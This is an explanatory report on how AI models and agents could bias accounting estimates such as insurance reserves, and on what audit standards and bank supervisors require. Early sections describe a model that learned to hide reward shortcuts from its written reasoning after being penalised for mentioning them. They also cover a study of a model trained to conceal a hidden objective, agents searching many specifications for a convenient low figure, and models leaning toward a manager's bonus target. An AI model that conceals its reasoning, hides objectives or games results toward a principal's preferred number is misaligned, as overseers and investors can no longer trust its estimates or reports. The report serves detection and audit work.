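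Developers can also make the reasoning less informative by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But signs of shortcuts in the answers became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

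The run wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. But such accidents also happen outside small experiments. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in around 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second independent incident of this kind.

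A company could make the same mistake with a reserving agent by penalising it whenever its reasoning mentions the profit target. The agent may then learn to leave the target out of its reasoning while still adjusting the reserve to help meet it. It would be safer to penalise estimates that change in a swap test, not the reasoning.

Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Some models can also control what they write in it, and developers may not know how well. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. Auditors may not get the full reasoning either, since the GPT models provide only summaries. Any mention of the bonus in the reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but its absence is weak evidence that the bonus had no influence.

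### Looking for an objective inside the model

A model that always prefers low reserves could pass a swap test and never mention the preference. Detecting this preference might require interpretability, the study of the numerical activity inside a model. Researchers can break this activity into patterns, called features, and check which respond to a concept such as a reward or a deadline. They can also search the training data for the source of the preference.

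Marks and colleagues tested such methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using interpretability, searches of the training data and carefully chosen prompts. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers. Anthropic's researchers later had AI agents try the same audit, and the agents succeeded in a minority of attempts.

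These results show that a hidden objective can be found, but an insurer's auditor would have a harder job. The teams were looking for a strong objective that somebody had planted. A tendency to lower reserves by 1% might be a side effect of thousands of approval ratings, and no single feature or document might explain it. Many insurers also use hosted models, so their auditors have the same access as the team that failed. The model's developer would have to run any search that needs more access, and it may not know which numbers the insurer's managers prefer.

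If an auditor finds a feature that seems to represent the profit target, its presence is weak evidence that the target influenced the reserve, because a model also needs to represent the target to answer ordinary questions about the budget. The auditor would have to suppress the feature and check whether the reserve changes while the claim files stay the same. This test follows the same logic as a swap test, but changes the model's internals instead of its documents.

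### Which instructions reduced the bias

So and Imas tested four instructions, adding one at a time to the prompts of models that reported to the chief executive. Without any of these instructions, the cut was larger by 9.7% of the budget when the bonus was at stake.

| Added instruction | Reduction in the extra cut, percentage points | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expect an external review | −1.4 | −7.0 to +4.4 |
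| Identify any conflicts of interest first | 2.4 | −3.0 to +7.8 |
| Consider all stakeholders | −0.6 | −5.7 to +4.6 |
| The bonus is a conflict and must not influence the recommendation | 7.8 | +3.7 to +11.8 |

A negative figure means the extra cut grew. Naming the bonus was the only instruction that clearly worked. It reduced the effect by 81%, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant. Changes in the hosted models could account for part of that reduction, because So and Imas collected some of the baseline data in April and tested this instruction in July. The reminder about stakeholders had almost no effect, perhaps because the chief executive is a stakeholder too.

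A company could write a similar instruction for reserves, telling the model that the profit target is irrelevant to the cost of the claims. It should then repeat the swap test with the instruction included, because mentioning the target also draws the model's attention to it. Even if the company keeps the target out of the file, the model could infer it from last year's accounts or a remark by the finance director, so the auditor should vary those as well.

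An agent's search needs a different remedy, since it can bias the estimate even when the agent doesn't know about a bonus. One option is to choose the analysis using one set of data and apply it unchanged to another. Gunsilius and colleagues ran the code that Luna had chosen in the simulations without real effects on new datasets, and it gave a significant result only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time.

An insurer could let the agent choose its method using last year's claims, then freeze the code before this year's claims arrive. The agent could no longer pick a method because it gave a low figure this year. But a method that caps large claims would lower the reserve every year, so the insurer would still have to compare the method's past estimates with the full cost of the claims.

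## What auditors and supervisors require

An auditor can rerun a reserving model or replay an agent's search only if the company has kept the code, data and prompts. The main audit standards don't list which records of an AI system a company must keep, but they require auditors to look for management bias in estimates, which gives an auditor grounds to ask for most of these records.

### Method, data and assumptions

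The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes audit standards that many countries adopt. Its *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures* applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019. The Philippine standard-setter, the AASC, adopted the full text as *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*. The US equivalent is *AS 2501*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. AS 2501 replaced three older standards for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2020, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditing Accounting Estimates in the COVID 19 Environment* (2020). Neither ISA 540 nor AS 2501 has separate rules for AI.

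Auditing standards let the auditor test how the company made the estimate, make an independent estimate, or look at what happened after the year-end. Later events provide little evidence about liability claims that take years to settle, so an auditor testing a reserve for such claims relies mostly on the first two methods.

When testing the company's process, an auditor under the international standard must ask whether the method, assumptions and data are appropriate, whether any changes from last year are justified, and whether the choices show signs of bias. If the company uses a complex model, the auditor must also check that it is designed to measure what the accounting rules require. The $80.0 million reserve from the model that minimises absolute error should fail this check if the rules require the expected cost, because the model estimates the median. The auditor must also check that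 any overlay is appropriate and that the data stayed accurate and complete, which should reveal the cap on large claims.

Under the US standard, if the company has determined that different methods give significantly different estimates, the auditor should find out why it chose one and evaluate the choice. This clearly covers an insurer that compared $95.8 million with $91.2 million. It is less clear whether it covers an insurer whose agent fitted both models and reported only one, because nobody at the company may know that the results differed. The international standard is more helpful in that case. If management hasn't taken appropriate steps to understand the uncertainty in an estimate, the auditor must ask it to do more. If the response is inadequate, the auditor must make an independent estimate where practicable. If nobody read the agent's log, an auditor could reasonably conclude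 that management hadn't taken appropriate steps to understand the uncertainty.

The international standard treats it as a sign of bias when a company picks the most favourable end of the range for every assumption. A company choosing at random among three values for each of four assumptions would do this only about 1.2% of the time. But an agent searching for a low total might not show this sign. If the 324 specifications in the earlier example had the same 3% spread, about 30 would give $92 million or less, and the agent could report one in which some assumptions raise the reserve.

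### When $92 million counts as a misstatement

Whether the insurer has to correct its $92 million reserve depends on how precise the auditor's evidence is. If the evidence supports a single figure of $95.8 million, the $3.8 million difference is a misstatement. If it supports a range from $93 million to $99 million, the misstatement is the $1 million between the reserve and the bottom of the range. If it supports a range from $90.2 million to $101.4 million, there is no misstatement.

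Under the international standard, an auditor's range of reasonable estimates can be several times wider than the smallest error that would matter to investors, especially in insurance and banking. So the more uncertain an estimate is, the more freedom management has to choose the figure.

Auditors have to consider bias even when a figure is inside the range and, under the international standard, even when each of management's judgments is reasonable on its own. A company whose estimates consistently fall at the favourable end may be biased. The PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate bias across all the estimates, including the cumulative effect of changes. Under the international standard, signs of bias aren't misstatements in themselves. They can lead an auditor to ask more questions or doubt other estimates, but they don't show what the figure should be. An auditor who suspects that a language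 model shifted the reserve from $95.8 million to $94.5 million would therefore need much more precise evidence to make the insurer change it.

### Looking back at last year's reserve

The international standard also requires auditors to review how earlier estimates turned out, or how the company has since revised them, to judge how much risk there is in this year's estimate. The PCAOB has a similar requirement in a separate standard on fraud. A large difference between last year's estimate and the outcome or revised figure may also show that last year's accounts were wrong, for example if management overlooked information that it had or could reasonably have obtained.

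An agent's log could make this review much more useful. Suppose the insurer booked $92 million for claims last year and now expects them to cost $95.8 million. Without a log, the company can attribute the gap to bad luck. But a log might show that the agent fitted 20 models last year and that their estimates averaged $95.8 million, in which case the company already had evidence that its figure was low. The auditor would still have to decide whether management should have taken the rejected estimates into account.

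Goodwill has no final cost to compare with the estimate, but an auditor can compare last year's cash flow forecasts with actual cash flows. This tests the forecasts but not the discount rate or long-run growth rate.

### What the auditor would have to request

The table applies the audit standards to the insurer. The requests go further than the standards' wording, which doesn't mention prompts or agent logs.

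| How the reserve could have become biased | What to request | Support in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned from reserves that were too low | The source of the training labels, and final costs for the same claims | Data must be relevant and reliable |
| The builder capped claims or used an unsuitable training target | The original claims and the measure of error | Data must be complete, and the model must fit its purpose |
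| People chose among models | Every specification they fitted, with its result and date | The auditor must evaluate the choice of method |
| Management added an overlay | The model's raw output, and who approved the overlay and why | Adjustments must be appropriate |
| An agent searched for a low figure | The full log, including abandoned and repeated sessions | The auditor must look for bias in the choice of method |
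| The agent had a profit target | Its instructions and any rewards used to train it | Auditors may ask how management deals with incentives for bias |
| A language model leaned towards its principal's number | The prompts, every document it could read, the model version and its saved answers | Only the general duty to look for bias |

Auditors already ask about managers' bonuses. If a language model made the estimate, they would also have to ask whether it had access to information about those bonuses, the budget or last year's reserve.

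The order of events matters as much as the documents. Suppose the log shows an estimate of $95.8 million at 9:00. At 9:20 the finance director tells the agent that the rise in repair costs is over, and at 9:25 the agent reports $91.2 million. The auditor can see that the director's statement probably lowered the reserve by $4.6 million, and can ask what evidence the director had for it. If the company saved only the final prompt and the final answer, the statement would look like one of many background facts.

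### Rules for banks' models and home valuations

Banks have had separate guidance on models since 2011. On 17 April 2026, US supervisors replaced the original version, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that objective experts with enough independence and influence challenge a bank's models, and that banks address conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

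The SR 26-2 guidance covers a machine learning model that calculates a loan-loss allowance but excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". So if an agent tries 100 models and the bank adopts one, the guidance applies to the adopted model but not to the agent that chose it. Banks must decide for themselves how to control the agent. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

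The guidance encourages business managers to question a model's assumptions, particularly when its results are unexpected. These questions can reveal mistakes, but they will bias the estimate if managers ask them only about unwelcome results. A bank could reduce this risk by requiring the same review of unexpectedly convenient results.

More detailed guidance might not have prevented the earlier cases. SR 11-7 already existed when JPMorgan approved its new value-at-risk model in 2012 and when Silicon Valley Bank changed its deposit assumption in 2022.

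The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority is more specific about accounts in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models for capital requirements. It expects these banks to make a senior manager responsible for model risk, to have someone independent review adjustments to models' output, and to report regularly to the audit committee on how well they manage model risk in financial reporting. The independent review covers overlays, and holding a senior manager responsible makes it harder to blame the model.

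A US rule on automated home valuations is narrower but binding. Its effective date is 1 October 2025, according to FHFA, the federal housing finance regulator. It covers lenders and firms that package mortgages into securities when they use a model to value a borrower's main home. According to *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Help Ensure Credibility and Integrity*, from the consumer finance regulator CFPB, both need controls designed to ensure confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination law.

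These valuations aren't accounting estimates, though a bank may use similar ones to estimate its loss if a borrower defaulted. An equivalent rule for reserves would cover a finance director who expects a bonus and removes large claims from the training data. Random testing would also help, because management couldn't choose which estimates the tester examined.

### What audit regulators have said about AI

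US audit regulators have acknowledged that AI is changing their field, but have published little on how to audit AI-made estimates. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* explains that the PCAOB's recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't specifically cover AI. There is also no formal safe harbour, so audit firms assume that the older standards permit AI as long as firms validate it properly.

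In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho called for "clear principle-based guidance" on model validation, documentation and quality control, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The PCAOB got new leadership in early 2026 and asked the public what its priorities should be. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that respondents put AI near the top in dozens of letters.

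Ho's remarks were about auditors' own use of AI. Guidance on that use could improve audits without covering what auditors should request from a company whose AI agent has tried 100 models.

### Auditors' reliance on their own AI

An auditor who makes an independent estimate with AI still has to decide how large a correction to propose to management's estimate. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors propose smaller corrections when the contrary evidence comes from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist. The working paper *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* describes the experiment in detail.

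The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest firms, with about four years' experience on average. Each reviewed a fictional bank's loan-loss allowance, and the audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its profit by $28 million. The evidence was the same for everyone, but some participants read that it came from specialists and others from an AI system. The researchers also varied whether the bank had valued its collateral with a structured method based on market data or relied on its staff's judgment. The table gives the average correction auditors proposed.

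| Bank's method | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Structured, using market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Based on staff judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

The bank's structured method was probably biased too. It used only the two most aggressive of three property price indices, and auditors could see this in the reports. The method's orderly appearance seems to have made the bank's figure more convincing when the opposing evidence came from AI. A company that estimates its reserve with a machine learning model could benefit in the same way.

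As an illustration, if auditors corrected the same share of the insurer's $3.8 million shortfall, the reserve would rise from $92 million to about $94.7 million with evidence from specialists, but only to about $93.5 million with evidence from AI. The finding that the effect depends on the bank's method is fragile, since it lost statistical significance when the researchers included 29 people who had misidentified the source of the evidence or the bank's method. Only 4% of the participants had used AI on an audit, so auditors who work with it every day may react differently.

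Auditors' reliance on a system also depends on how their firm describes it. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, gave 100 auditors a case in which an oil and gas company had written down a patent and the audit firm's system indicated a further loss of $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the system could learn and adapt, and others read that its methods were fixed. When the outlook for gas prices was uncertain, those who read that the system could learn proposed an average correction of $6.6 million, compared with $5.0 million for those who read that its methods were fixed. When the outlook was more certain, the averages were $5.7 million for the learning system and $6.7 million for the fixed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

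The gap under high uncertainty is only suggestive on its own (one-tailed p = 0.06), but a second experiment with 145 business graduates found the same preference for a learning system. The system's estimate of the patent was the same whichever description the auditors read, so the description alone seems to have changed how much they trusted it. That added trust could help auditors resist a biased estimate when uncertainty is high. But a system that keeps learning is harder to check later, because the version that produced the estimate may no longer exist unless someone saved it.

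Pressure within the audit firm may matter more than the tool. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment with auditors whose supervisor worried that they had been too sensitive to signs of impairment. When a more sophisticated tool was available, these auditors were more likely to believe that the supervisor would reward a conclusion the client preferred. Better software could therefore give auditors more reason to agree with the client.

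The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives decided how far to reduce the value of a fictional company's patent after an audit. The Goizueta Business School reports that they accepted larger reductions when both the company and the auditor used AI, because they considered the auditor's figure more accurate. Their bonuses did not depend on the decision, so they may have accepted reductions more readily than they would at work.

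### Who answers for a reserve nobody asked for

Management remains responsible for an estimate even if an agent made it. Under the international standard, assumptions made by an expert management hires become management's own when it uses them. The same reasoning should apply to an agent's assumptions. The insurer also has to deal with a misstated reserve even if no one intended the misstatement.

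According to the AASC's text, "Where there is intention to mislead, management bias is fraudulent in nature." The IASB's rules forbid even small errors if they are deliberate.

A finance director who asks the agent in writing for a $92 million reserve leaves evidence as direct as JPMorgan's emails. A request to keep the company on plan is less direct evidence. If the budget was in the files by accident, the agent may even have used it without the director knowing. An auditor can't tell from the reserve alone which of these happened.

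Proof of intent would therefore depend more on what the director knew and did after seeing the result. It would be suspicious if the director repeatedly rejected estimates above $92 million, then accepted the first one below that figure without questions. If a test in March had also shown the model lowering reserves by $1.3 million when a bonus was at stake, and the director still used it unchanged in December, the bias would no longer be a surprise. US courts generally accept recklessness as well as deliberate deception in civil securities fraud cases, so ignoring such a warning could be enough.

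The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of what a person intended. A mention of the bonus may show what influenced the model, but the director may never have read it. An investigator would need to know who opened the log and when.

Current rules give managers some reason not to look at the estimates an AI agent rejected. Auditors must ask management to confirm in writing that its methods, assumptions and data were appropriate, and may ask it to confirm that its judgments took account of all the relevant information it was aware of. A director who never opened the agent's log can sign this truthfully. A better statement would confirm that the director had seen the rejected estimates and could explain why the booked one was preferable. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat less when they have to specify the false report themselves, which suggests that such a statement might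 also deter some directors from booking a biased estimate.

### What heavier documentation would cost

An agent's log costs almost nothing to save but is expensive to read. If an expert needs half an hour for each specification and charges $300 an hour, reviewing all 324 would cost $48,600, while reviewing a sample of 20 would cost $3,000.

The benefit is harder to estimate because a biased reserve mostly moves profit between years. Suppose each dollar of misstatement causes 10 cents of real harm, for example through undeserved bonuses and mispriced shares. Preventing a $3.8 million shortfall is then worth $380,000. If reviews always prevented the shortfall, the full review would be worthwhile when at least 13% of such reserves were biased, and the sample review when at least 0.8% were. Nobody knows the true share, and a sample would miss some cases, but on these figures it makes sense to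 save everything, read a small sample, and do a full review when something looks wrong.

More written explanation could make matters worse, because a language model can justify $92 million in a hundred pages as easily as in one, and the auditors in the experiments already trusted orderly methods. Detail does have some value, since the abstract of *Tell Me More?* reports that auditors showed signs of discounting AI evidence when the explanation had little detail. But raw records would help an auditor more than a longer memo, and a one-page summary could list the number of specifications, the spread of their results and where the booked figure falls among them.

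Auditors also need the skills to use these records. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes experiments in which highly experienced auditors largely ranked advanced data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. The company has to protect saved prompts because they can contain claimants' medical details.

The most serious objection to a recording requirement is that it could lead managers to search for a favorable model where nothing is recorded. A manager could try 100 specifications on a private account, then ask the company's agent to run only the one that gives $92 million. The official log would contain a single, well-documented model. An auditor might still become suspicious if fresh copies of the agent, given the same files and no instructions about the method, almost never chose that specification.
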